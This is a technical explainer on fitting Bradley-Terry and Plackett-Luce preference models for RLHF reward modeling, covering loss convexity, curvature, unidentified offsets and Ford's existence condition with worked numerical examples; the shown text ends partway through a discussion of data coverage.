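# Fitting Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce preference models: convexity, curvature and data coverage

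## The two preference models and the loss that is fitted

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that one of two contenders beats the other, for example that a chess player wins a game or that a reader prefers one of two chatbot answers. Each contender has a score, and the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. The Plackett-Luce model extends this idea from pairs to whole rankings. Both models come from twentieth-century statistics and psychology, and AI developers now use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of training language models towards behaviour that people like. RLHF starts with human comparisons, which developers usually turn into a numerical reward by fitting one of the two models.

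Fitting means searching for the parameters that minimize a function called the loss. How much to trust the result depends on the shape of that function. If the loss has a single minimum and rises steeply in every direction around it, the comparisons determine the reward precisely. If it is nearly flat in some direction around the minimum, quite different rewards explain the same comparisons almost equally well, and which one training produces is partly a matter of chance.

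### From human choices to a reward model

Each example in the data consists of a prompt, a few responses to it and a person's judgment of them. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the person can pick the better of two responses, rate each one on a scale, or rank a set. Ratings look the most informative, but people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores in early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). On synthetic tasks in the same paper, comparisons were almost as useful as fine-grained scores.

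People can compare video clips as well as text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. They could also call a tie, which the researchers recorded as half a vote for each clip, or declare the pair incomparable, which excluded it from the data. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four text continuations, since someone who has already read the prompt can judge several continuations without rereading it. When Ziegler and colleagues made these four-way choices themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human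 feedback* (2022), labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt and agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, called the reward or score. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the usual construction, which adds a small linear layer to a language model to convert its final hidden state (the vector of numbers the network computes from the text) into a score. Training adjusts the parameters until preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. The trained reward model then replaces the human judge while reinforcement learning trains the language model itself, called the policy, to earn high scores. Because people disagree about which responses are better, no set of scores can reproduce every label, so the rule that links scores to choices has to be a probability.

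### The Bradley-Terry model

Write r_A and r_B for the scores of two options. The Bradley-Terry model sets

P(A ≻ B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The symbol ≻ means "preferred to", and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 1/2 at z = 0. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives the second form. This form depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the probability. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98.

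Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 1.0 and response B a score of 0.2, and the labeler picks A. The margin m is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score, so m = 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The model therefore gave this choice a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) = 1 / 1.449, or 0.69.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect some two dozen justifications for using this formula rather than another S-shaped curve. One of the simplest, which I. J. Good published in 1955, assumes that odds multiply along a chain. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 6-to-1 favourite over C. Let τ(A, B) be the logarithm of the odds that A beats B. Multiplying odds means adding their logarithms, so τ(A, B) + τ(B, C) = τ(A, C). If we fix C as a reference option and define the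 scores r_A = τ(A, C) and r_B = τ(B, C), then τ(A, B) = r_A − r_B, which is the Bradley-Terry model. The main alternative, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fits are usually very similar in practice.

Human judgments may not fit this model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives rock-paper-scissors as the standard example: if A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no three scores can match all three preferences. The model also doesn't account for careless errors. Its probability that the lower-scored option wins approaches zero as the margin grows, but a tired labeler clicks the wrong button at about the same rate however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers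 at random, which changes the probability from σ(m) to 0.9σ(m) + 0.05.

### The Plackett-Luce model

A labeler who ranks several responses makes, in effect, a string of choices: the best of all of them, then the best of what is left, and so on down. The Plackett-Luce model takes this literally. At each stage the chance of picking an option is proportional to e^(score), a rule that machine learning calls the softmax. For K options, numbered in the order the labeler put them, the probability of the whole ranking is the product of the stages:

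P(1 ≻ 2 ≻ … ≻ K) = ∏ e^(r_j) / (e^(r_j) + e^(r_(j+1)) + … + e^(r_K)), for j = 1, …, K − 1.

The product can stop at K − 1 because the last remaining option is chosen with probability 1. When K = 2, the only factor is e^(r_1) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2)), which is the Bradley-Terry probability.

Adding a third response C with score −0.5 to the example gives three exponentials, 2.718, 1.221 and 0.607, which sum to 4.546. A comes first with probability 2.718 / 4.546 = 0.60. B then beats C with probability 1.221 / 1.828 = 0.67. The ranking A ≻ B ≻ C therefore has probability 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40.

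Fang and colleagues explain that if we add an independent random error from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) to each score and sort the options by the totals, the resulting orders follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly.

Both models assume Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on the other options. This is convenient but sometimes wrong. In the textbook counterexample, a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus. If half the buses are painted blue, the axiom gives the car, the red bus and the blue bus a probability of one third each, even though the commuter has no new reason to drive less. A similar problem arises when a labeler ranks a set containing two near-copies of the same response.

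### From chess players to shared features

Ernst Zermelo introduced the pairwise model in 1929 (Hamilton and colleagues date the work to 1928) to rate chess players, and he called the parameters *Spielstärken*, playing strengths. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Duncan Luce published his axiom in 1959, and Robin Plackett published his paper on the analysis of permutations in 1975. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used the pairwise formula for reward modeling in deep reinforcement learning, and in 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied a softmax version to language models.

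Whether each item has its own score matters for every question about data coverage. Zermelo gave each player a separate strength, so n players have n unknown numbers, and a game between two players bears directly on only their two numbers. This setting, called free scores, is still used, for instance to rank language models from people's votes. It cannot work for a reward model, because labelers have seen almost none of the responses that the policy will write.

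Reward models therefore compute the score from features that all responses share. In the linear version, each option has a feature vector φ, a list of d numbers that describe it, and the reward r = θᵀφ is the sum of these features, each multiplied by its parameter in θ. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) takes φ to be the output of a pretrained language model without its last layer, and holds it fixed to study how well comparisons determine θ. Real training runs usually adjust φ as well, so the linear reward is a simplification, but a very useful one.

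Suppose each response has two features, the number of correct steps and the number of off-topic sentences, and let θ = (0.6, −0.2). Response A has features (3, 4) and scores 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0. Response B has features (1, 2) and scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If A wins, the feature difference is x = φ(winner) − φ(loser) = (2, 2), and the margin is m = θᵀx = 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, which equals the difference between the two scores. A new response with features (2, 1), which nobody has compared with anything, also scores 1.0. That score may not be reliable, because the single comparison between A and B cannot separate the effects of the two features.

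Free scores are a special case of the linear reward, so any general result about the linear reward also holds for them. If option i has the feature vector e_i, with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, then θ is the list of scores. A win of i over j then has feature difference x = e_i − e_j. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) writes the classical model in this form.

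### The preference loss

Maximum likelihood is the standard recipe for fitting: choose the θ under which the labels that people actually gave are most probable. If the n comparisons are independent given the options, their joint probability is the product of the σ(m_i). Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward, so one takes logarithms, which turns the product into a sum, and flips the sign, which turns maximizing into minimizing. Each pair contributes

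−log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)),

and the preference loss is the average over the data:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−θᵀx_i)).

Papers write the term both ways, as Lambert notes, and the two forms are the same function. Any θ that minimizes L is a maximum-likelihood estimate, though a minimizer may not exist. In the running example the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37 (logarithms are natural throughout). Had the labeler picked B, the margin would have been −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The loss is close to zero when the model is confident and correct, and roughly the size of the margin when it is confident and wrong.

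For a ranking the same steps give one term per stage,

−log P(1 ≻ … ≻ K) = Σ [ log(e^(θᵀφ_j) + … + e^(θᵀφ_K)) − θᵀφ_j ], for j = 1, …, K − 1,

and the loss again averages this over the rankings in the data. For A ≻ B ≻ C it comes to 0.51 + 0.40 = 0.92 after rounding. When the labeler names only the best of the set, as in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, only the first stage remains. (Their paper prints this loss without its minus sign, which can confuse anyone who checks the formula.)

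InstructGPT's developers instead split each ranking into all its pairs, 6 for four responses and 36 for nine, and averaged the pairwise loss over them. In the three-response example, the pairs have margins 0.8, 1.5 and 0.7 and losses 0.37, 0.20 and 0.40, which sum to 0.98, while the Plackett-Luce loss is 0.92. The two objectives differ because the split treats the pairs as separate pieces of evidence, although they all come from one ranking. When the developers shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the correlation between them made the reward model overfit in a single pass. They fixed this by keeping all pairs from a prompt together in one training step. Zhu and colleagues prove that under the Plackett-Luce model both methods converge to the true parameters in the directions that the data cover, and that the full ranking likelihood is more precise with enough data.

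### Slope and curvature

Four terms from calculus and linear algebra describe the shape of a loss.

The gradient is the slope of the loss. For a single comparison, the loss is a curve over the margin m. At m = 0.8 its slope is −0.31, so raising the margin by 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.03. With two parameters, the loss is a surface over a plane, and the gradient is an arrow in that plane pointing in the direction of steepest increase. The arrow's length is the slope in that direction, which is zero at the bottom of a valley.

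The Hessian describes how the slope changes from point to point. On the same curve, the slope at m = 0.9 is −0.29, a change of 0.02 over a step of 0.1, so the second derivative, which is the Hessian in one dimension, is about 0.2. In two dimensions, the Hessian H is a 2 × 2 table of second derivatives, and the curvature along any direction v of length 1 is vᵀHv. For example, the Hessian of f(a, b) = 2a² + ½b² has 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so f has curvature 4 along a and a gentler curvature of 1 along b.

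Those two numbers are the eigenvalues of H. An eigenvector is a direction v that H only multiplies by a number λ, so Hv = λv, and the eigenvalue λ is the curvature in that direction. Rotating the valley on the map rotates the eigenvectors with it but doesn't change the eigenvalues. The curvature in every direction lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues, which is why much of the theory of preference data is about the smallest one.

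A symmetric matrix such as H is positive semidefinite if vᵀHv ≥ 0 for every v, or equivalently if it has no negative eigenvalues. This means the surface does not bend downward in any direction. If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, the surface is a bowl with a single lowest point. If they are 4 and 0, it is a trough, and the loss is constant along its floor. If they are 4 and −1, it is a saddle, which slopes down on two sides, and its Hessian is not positive semidefinite. When the reward is linear in θ, the preference loss can look like a bowl or a trough around any given point, but never like a saddle.

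## Why the loss is convex, and what would break this

A function is convex if the straight line joining any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. For the preference loss L this means

L(tθ + (1 − t)θ′) ≤ t L(θ) + (1 − t) L(θ′)

for any two parameter vectors θ and θ′ and any t between 0 and 1. A smooth function of one variable is convex exactly when its second derivative is never negative. With several parameters it is enough to check every straight line through the parameter space, since the inequality only involves two points and the segment between them. Both proofs therefore come down to calculus in one variable.

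### The proof for pairs

Write ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) for the loss on one comparison. Its slope is

ℓ′(m) = −e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m)) = σ(m) − 1.

The logistic function has derivative σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so differentiating again gives

ℓ″(m) = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)).

Both factors lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the second derivative is positive at every margin. At m = 0.8 it is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.21.

The loss depends on θ only through the margin m = θᵀx, which is linear in θ. If θ gives the margin m and θ′ gives m′, the mixture tθ + (1 − t)θ′ gives tm + (1 − t)m′, so the convexity inequality for ℓ also holds for the loss as a function of θ. In the earlier comparison with x = (2, 2), the parameters (0.6, −0.2) give a margin of 0.8 and a loss of 0.37, while (−0.4, −0.2) give a margin of −1.2 and a loss of 1.46. Their midpoint, (0.1, −0.2), gives a margin of −0.2 and a loss of 0.80, which is below the average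 of the two losses, 0.92.

Finally, L is the average of n such terms, one per comparison. Each term satisfies the inequality, so their average does too.

The proof doesn't depend on the labels, so the loss is convex even if they are random. The features φ can be any function of the text, however complicated, as long as φ stays fixed during the fit. If training also adjusts φ, as it usually does in a neural reward model, the margin is no longer linear in the parameters and the second step of the proof fails.

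### The proof for rankings

Each stage of a ranking adds log(e^(r_j) + … + e^(r_K)) − r_j to the loss. Only the first term, the log-sum-exp of the remaining scores, can curve.

Move the parameters along a line, θ + sv, where v is a fixed direction and s is how far we have gone. The score of option k then changes at the constant rate a_k = vᵀφ_k. Let p_k be the softmax probability of picking option k from those that remain. The first derivative of the log-sum-exp with respect to s is Σ p_k a_k, the average rate under the model's own choice probabilities. Each p_k itself changes at the rate p_k(a_k − Σ p_i a_i), so the second derivative is

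Σ p_k a_k² − (Σ p_k a_k)².

This is the variance of the rates a_k when option k has probability p_k. The −r_j term is linear, so it adds nothing to the second derivative. Since a variance is never negative, the loss at every stage is convex, and so is the sum over stages.

In the three-response example, with scores 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5, suppose we raise A's score at rate 1, hold B's fixed and lower C's at rate 1. The first-stage probabilities are 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13, and the variance of the rates is 0.52. At the second stage only B and C remain, with probabilities 0.67 and 0.33, and the variance is 0.22. The curvature of the loss for the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C along this line is the sum of the two variances, 0.74. With only two options, the variance is p(1 − p)(a_1 − a_2)², so the pairwise result is a special case.

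### What convexity guarantees

Every local minimum of a convex loss is a global minimum. Suppose θ₀ were a local minimum and some other θ₁ had a lower loss. By convexity, every point after θ₀ on the segment to θ₁ would also have a lower loss than θ₀. Some of these points are arbitrarily close to θ₀, so θ₀ could not be a local minimum. Convexity also implies that any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum. If two training runs on the same data stop at different losses, at least one of them has not reached the minimum.

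The minimizers also form a convex set, meaning that every point on the segment between two minimizers is a minimizer. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012) use this in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* to show that if no minimizer gives two options the same score, all minimizers rank the options in the same order. If one minimizer put A above B and another put B above A, some minimizer on the segment between them would give A and B the same score.

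Convexity doesn't guarantee that a minimum exists, that it is unique, or that the search for it is fast. With a single comparison, the loss log(1 + e^(−m)) keeps falling toward zero as m grows but never reaches it, so there is no minimum. There may also be more than one minimum, because adding a constant to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood unchanged, as Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2019) point out in *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data*. Hamilton and colleagues describe this log-likelihood as strictly concave in the scores, which is true only with a constraint that fixes the level of the scores. Zhu and colleagues search only among parameter vectors below a fixed length, which ensures that a minimizer exists, and accept any minimizer if there are several.

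Convexity does not guarantee that the model is right. Suppose three options form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, where each beats the next nine times in ten, and each pair is compared equally often. The loss is convex and has its minimum where all three scores are equal, so the fitted model gives every comparison a probability of one half and misses the cycle.

### Raw strengths and the change of variable

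The Bradley-Terry model is often written in strengths π rather than scores r. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, for example, team i beats team j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). This is the same model with π = e^r, but the loss is not convex in π.

If a team of strength π plays a rival of strength 1, it loses with probability 1 / (1 + π), so a defeat adds log(1 + π) to the loss. The second derivative of this term is −1 / (1 + π)², which is negative everywhere, so the term is concave in π. It equals 0.69 at π = 1 and 2.30 at π = 9. At the midpoint, π = 5, it equals 1.79, well above the average of those two values, 1.50.

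With π = e^w, the loss becomes log(1 + e^w). Its second derivative, σ(w)(1 − σ(w)), is always positive, so the loss is convex again. Taking logarithms spreads out the small strengths and compresses the large ones enough to change the curve from concave to convex.

The failure of convexity in raw strengths is fairly harmless. With one win and one defeat against the rival, the total loss is 2 log(1 + π) − log π, which is concave once π exceeds about 2.4 but still has a single minimum, at π = 1. A change of variable that is continuous in both directions moves local minima without creating or removing any, so a loss that is convex in w can't have a false minimum in π. Working in π, we do lose the easy proof of this and the standard theory of how fast convex optimization converges. Vojnovic and colleagues state all their convergence results in the logarithmic form.

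### Other kinds of noise

A small change to the choice probabilities can make the loss non-convex. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless labelers by replacing σ(m) with 0.9σ(m) + 0.05. The loss on a comparison can then never exceed −log 0.05, or about 3.0, however wrong the model is. A convex function bounded above on the whole line must be constant, and this loss isn't constant, so it can't be convex. It is concave for margins below about −1.5.

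Correcting for mislabeled comparisons can create local minima that are not global. Take a reward with one parameter θ, five comparisons with feature difference 1 and one with feature difference −10. Gradient descent with small steps from θ = 0 moves left and stops near θ = −0.11, where the total loss is 4.04. The total loss is lower at θ = 3, at 3.48, because the model fits the first five comparisons and treats the sixth as a labeling error. Between these two regions the loss is higher. The ordinary logistic loss on the same data has a single minimum, near θ = −0.10. The correction stops one badly mislabeled pair from dominating the fit, but it can also make the result depend on the starting point.

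The loss stays convex under the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which uses a normal curve. In suitable units, the preferred option is chosen with probability Φ(m), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and ϕ is its density. With h = ϕ(m) / Φ(m), the second derivative of −log Φ(m) is h(h + m). This is positive for m ≥ 0 because h is positive, and for m < 0 because ϕ(m) > |m|Φ(m), a standard bound on the normal tail.

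Ranking probabilities are harder to compute under Thurstone's model. Each option receives its score plus independent normal noise, and the probability of a ranking is the chance that the K totals come out in that order, which is a K-fold nested integral with no simple formula. In 2012, Azari Soufiani and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm for maximizing this likelihood, so they approximated the necessary averages by random sampling. The integral is easier to compute than it looks, because with independent noise each inner integral depends on just one outer variable and a computer can tabulate them one after another. This shortcut doesn't work when the noise is correlated.

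Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that the ranking loss is convex whenever each option's noise has a log-concave density (one whose logarithm is concave). A ranking is a set of inequalities, each requiring one option's score plus noise to exceed the next option's. These inequalities are linear in the scores and noise together, and a general theorem then makes the probability of satisfying all of them log-concave in the scores, so the loss is convex. The normal and Gumbel densities are both log-concave, and the Gumbel case gives a second proof of convexity for Plackett-Luce.

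Their introduction also lists Cauchy noise among the cases covered, but the Cauchy density is not log-concave because its tails are too heavy. With standard Cauchy noise on both options, the pairwise loss is 2.77 at a margin of −10, 3.45 at −20 and 3.85 at −30. The loss is not convex, since the middle value is above the average of the other two.

Normal noise may also be more realistic. Azari Soufiani and colleagues compared models on two real datasets, public election votes and sushi preferences. Unless there was very little data, a model with normal noise fitted better than Plackett-Luce on likelihood, predictive likelihood and a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. Plackett-Luce's main advantage over Thurstone is that it is easy to compute.

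### What a ranking costs to evaluate

Once the scores are known, computing the Plackett-Luce loss of a full ranking of K options takes about K steps. The denominators of the stages overlap, so they can be computed by starting from the bottom of the ranking and keeping a running total. Computing each one from scratch would take around K²/2 additions. For A ≻ B ≻ C, the exponentials from last to first are 0.607, 1.221 and 2.718, and the running totals are 0.607, 1.828 and 4.546. The logarithms of the last two totals are 0.60 and 1.51. Subtracting the scores 0.2 and 1.0 leaves 0.40 and 0.51, which sum, up to rounding, to the loss of 0.92 found earlier. A ranking of nine responses needs nine exponentials, eight additions and eight logarithms. For a language model, this takes far less compute than producing the nine scores.

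This simplification depends on knowing the full order. If a labeler gives two responses five stars and a third one star, we know that the first two beat the third but not which of them is better. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) treats such a partial order as the set of all full rankings that agree with it, so its probability is the sum of their probabilities. With the scores of the running example, A and B both beat C with probability 0.40 + 0.22 = 0.62, where the two terms are the probabilities of A ≻ B ≻ C and B ≻ A ≻ C.

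Some of these sums simplify. If the labeler names only the best of four, the sum runs over six rankings but equals a single softmax probability. If the labeler ranks the top few and leaves the rest unordered, the later stages drop out. The sum does not simplify this way when the unordered group is at the top. Ma, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference*, study options sorted into ordered groups with unknown order inside each group, as in data from star ratings and clicks. Computing the sum directly takes on the order of N + S! steps, where N is the number of options and S is the size of the largest group other than the bottom one. For a group of 20, that is more than 10¹⁸ steps.

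They avoid the factorial by going back to Gumbel noise. All members of a group A beat all members of a group B exactly when each member of A beats the best of B. Once we fix the noisy total of that best member, the members of A succeed or fail independently, so their joint probability is a simple product. Averaging over the best member's total leaves a one-dimensional integral:

P(A ≻ B) = ∫₀¹ ∏ (1 − u^(e^(r_a − r_B))) du,

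where the product runs over the members a of group A and r_B is the log-sum-exp of the scores in B. For the three-response example it gives 0.62 again. For a fixed numerical accuracy, the cost falls to around N + S³ steps. In a full ranking every group has one member, so S = 1 and the cost is proportional to N.

The loss stays convex when the data are partial orders, but it takes more compute. Azari Soufiani and colleagues show convexity for a labeler who ranks a few options and leaves the rest unordered below them. Their argument uses only linear inequalities between noisy scores, and any partial order is a set of such inequalities, so it also applies to star ratings.

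### Searching over orders instead of scores

Kemeny ranking uses no scores. It chooses the order that disagrees with the fewest pairwise votes. This is also a maximum-likelihood estimate, under a model that goes back to Condorcet. In that model there is a true order, and each vote on a pair agrees with it with the same probability p > 1/2, however far apart the two options are.

Convexity has no meaning here, because there is no halfway point between two orders. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible orders, and there is no gradient to follow from a bad one to a better one. Azari Soufiani and colleagues cite a proof that finding the Kemeny winner is Θ₂ᵖ-complete. Since the class Θ₂ᵖ contains NP, the problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

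Fitting Bradley-Terry scores and sorting by them is quick, but the resulting order can differ from the Kemeny ranking, which is the order that disagrees with the fewest pairwise votes. Suppose three voters rank A ≻ B ≻ C and two rank B ≻ C ≻ A. A beats both rivals by three votes to two, and B beats C by five to none. The Kemeny ranking is A ≻ B ≻ C, which disagrees with four pairwise votes. If we split the same rankings into pairs and fit the Bradley-Terry model, B comes first. At the best fit each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number, and when every pair meets equally often, more wins means a higher score. B has seven wins and A has six. B's large win over C makes up for its narrow loss to A in the Bradley-Terry scores, which cannot happen under Kemeny's rule.

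### Mixtures of populations

A single set of scores describes one typical judge. If the labelers fall into groups with different tastes, we can give each group its own Plackett-Luce model and set the probability of a ranking to a weighted average over the groups. The loss is then the negative logarithm of a sum of probabilities, and it is no longer convex.

Suppose half the labelers rank A ≻ B ≻ C and the other half rank C ≻ B ≻ A. A mixture model with two equally weighted groups assigns (A, B, C) the scores (3, 0, −3) in the first group and (−3, 0, 3) in the second. Each observed ranking then has a probability of about 0.45, for an average loss of 0.79. Swapping the two groups' scores gives the same loss. Halfway between the two settings, all scores are zero, every ranking has probability 1/6, and the loss is 1.79. A convex loss could not exceed 0.79 there, so this loss is not convex.

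The swapped solution is harmless in itself because it only relabels the groups, but the starting point now matters. Most algorithms for this problem use expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating how likely each ranking is to come from each group and refitting each group's scores with those probabilities as weights. The refitting step is still convex, because it minimizes a sum of ordinary Plackett-Luce losses with non-negative weights, but the combined problem is not. According to Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, the usual random starting values can be poor, so users have to run the algorithm several times. To get a better start, they cluster the rankings by which option wins each pair, then estimate each cluster's scores from its pairwise win rates. They prove a bound on the error of this starting estimate.

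Even a perfect optimizer might not recover the groups. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that with k groups and at most 2k − 1 options, some quite different sets of groups produce exactly the same probabilities for every ranking, so no amount of data can tell them apart. For two groups, four options are enough to rule this out. For more groups, they prove a weaker guarantee. With up to six groups and at least eight options, or up to 24 groups and at least ten options, this happens only for exceptional scores and weights, which a random draw from a continuous distribution would hit with probability zero. Zhao and colleagues apply the result to an earlier analysis of an Irish election that sorted voters into four blocs from their rankings of five candidates. The theorem covers four groups with at most seven options, so a different set of blocs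 might explain the same votes equally well.

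## When a single finite best fit exists

Convexity makes every local minimum global, but there may still be many best parameter vectors, or none. One test detects both problems by computing vᵀx for every comparison, where v is a direction in parameter space and x is the comparison's feature difference. Moving θ by sv changes each margin by s·vᵀx.

If vᵀx = 0 for every comparison, moving along v changes no margin, so the loss stays constant. Moving any best fit along this flat direction therefore gives another best fit. If vᵀx ≥ 0 for every comparison and vᵀx > 0 for at least one, a condition called separation, moving along v improves some margins and worsens none. The loss then keeps falling however far we move, so no finite minimizer exists.

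Exactly one finite best fit exists if every nonzero v has a positive vᵀx for some comparison and a negative one for another. Moving in either direction along any line then drives some margin to minus infinity and the loss to infinity. A convex function that rises like this along every line has a minimum. The minimum is unique because the second derivative along v, the average of σ(m)(1 − σ(m))(vᵀx)², is positive everywhere. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) credit the full characterization to Albert and Anderson (1984).

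The earlier comparison between responses A and B, with x = (2, 2), has both problems. The direction (1, −1) is flat, and (1, 1) separates the data. Suppose a second labeler prefers a response with one fewer correct step and one fewer off-topic sentence, so x = (−1, −1). Adding this comparison removes the separation, and the loss reaches its minimum wherever θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.42. But (1, −1) is still flat, so the score of a response with features (2, 1), which is 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.42 + θ₁, can be any number.

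With d features, a unique finite fit needs at least d + 1 comparisons. If there are d or fewer and their feature differences x are linearly independent, some v satisfies vᵀx = 1 for all of them, so the data are separable and no finite best fit exists. If the differences are linearly dependent, they don't span the space, so the likelihood is flat in some direction and no best fit is unique.

### Offsets that the comparisons cannot detect

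With free scores, the direction (1, 1, …, 1) is always flat, because a constant added to every score cancels in each margin.

Reward models have a less obvious version of the same problem. Labelers usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so any feature that depends only on the prompt, such as prompt length, has the same value for both responses and cancels in x, and its parameter can take any value. *Poolwise* (2026) points out that adding a different constant for each prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry loss, the pairwise accuracy and the ranking within each prompt unchanged. But depending on the constants, the share of the reward's variance that lies between prompts can be anything from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

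The offsets don't matter when we choose among responses to one prompt. They also don't change which policy is best in reinforcement learning. The policy doesn't affect which prompts it gets, so the offsets add the same amount to every policy's average reward.

The fit does not determine how rewards compare across prompts. Suppose two responses to a cooking question score 1.0 and 0.2, and two responses to a legal question score −0.3 and −0.9. A developer who keeps only responses above 0.5 keeps one. Adding 2 to both legal scores gives an equally good fit, but the developer then keeps three responses, including both legal ones. Such a shift can also change which topic has the lowest average reward, so these averages don't reliably show where a chatbot is weakest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step before anyone uses such scores to route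 queries or block unsafe output.

In a linear model, gradient descent leaves these offsets at their starting values. The gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors x, and a flat direction is perpendicular to all of them, so no step moves along it. Removing the prompt-only features removes the ambiguity, but only by assuming that the offsets are zero. Ratings or comparisons between responses to different prompts can determine the offsets. *Poolwise* notes that a squared-error loss on ratings penalizes a wrong offset. Zhu and colleagues say their theory can accommodate comparisons across prompts, though it is less clear what a labeler should judge when one response is a recipe and the other is legal advice. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that the fitted reward converges to the true one up to an additive constant. If all comparisons stay within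 prompts and the model allows prompt offsets, there is one unknown constant per prompt.

For free scores, the standard fix is to require that the scores sum to zero. Other linear constraints also work, as long as adding a constant to every score would violate them. Zhu and colleagues apply the sum-to-zero constraint to the parameters of a general linear reward, where it can fail to remove a flat direction. In the two-feature example, the flat direction is (1, −1), whose entries already sum to zero, so the constraint doesn't remove it. The constraint also excludes the parameters (0.6, −0.2) that we started from. The remaining flat direction doesn't affect their error bounds, because the bounds apply only to error along directions that the comparisons cover.

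### Ford's condition

With free scores, a direction v assigns a number to each option, and the test requires v_i ≥ v_j whenever i beat j. If arrows drawn from the winner to the loser of every comparison lead from A to B and back to A, perhaps through other options, the inequalities force v_A = v_B.

In 1957 Lester Ford proved that a finite best fit exists and is unique, apart from the common constant, exactly when this graph is strongly connected, that is, when we can get from any option to any other by following arrows. Equivalently, however we split the options into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. According to *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022), the theorem holds under any linear constraint that removes the common constant.

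Suppose A beats B twice, B beats C twice, and C beats A once. The arrows form a loop, so Ford's condition holds, and the best fit has scores of 0.53, 0 and −0.53. If that last label is flipped so that A beats C, every comparison agrees with the order A ≻ B ≻ C, and no arrow leads back to A. Spreading the scores further apart then always lowers the loss, so no finite best fit exists.

Separation may affect only some of the options. If A beats B once, and B and C each beat the other once, A's score grows without bound while B's and C's stay equal. The total loss approaches 2 log 2, or about 1.39, because no scores can make both results between B and C likely. If A and B each beat C but never meet, both their scores grow without bound relative to C's, but the data don't determine how A compares with B.

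*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives a procedure for these cases. The procedure traces which options can reach which others and sets the fitted probability to 1 where the path runs only one way. It then drops those comparisons and fits the rest. According to the paper, when a fitting program hits its iteration limit, it is usually because some estimates don't exist. Recording a tie as half a vote for each side helps because it adds an arrow in each direction.

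### Near-certain outcomes and sparse designs

Ford's condition can only be checked after the labels are collected, but anyone planning a dataset would want to know beforehand how likely it is to hold. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, address this question for any set of compared pairs and any true scores, including scores so far apart that some outcomes are nearly certain.

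Their result uses the Fisher information, which here is the Hessian of the loss at the true scores. Each compared pair enters with weight p(1 − p) times its share of the comparisons, where p is the probability that one beats the other. A pair with p = 0.5 has a factor of 0.25, and a pair with p = 0.99 has only 0.0099. The smallest eigenvalue is zero because of the common constant. Let λ₂ be the second smallest. Bong and Rinaldo prove that with d options and n comparisons, if

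λ₂ ≥ 2 log d / n,

then Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√d.

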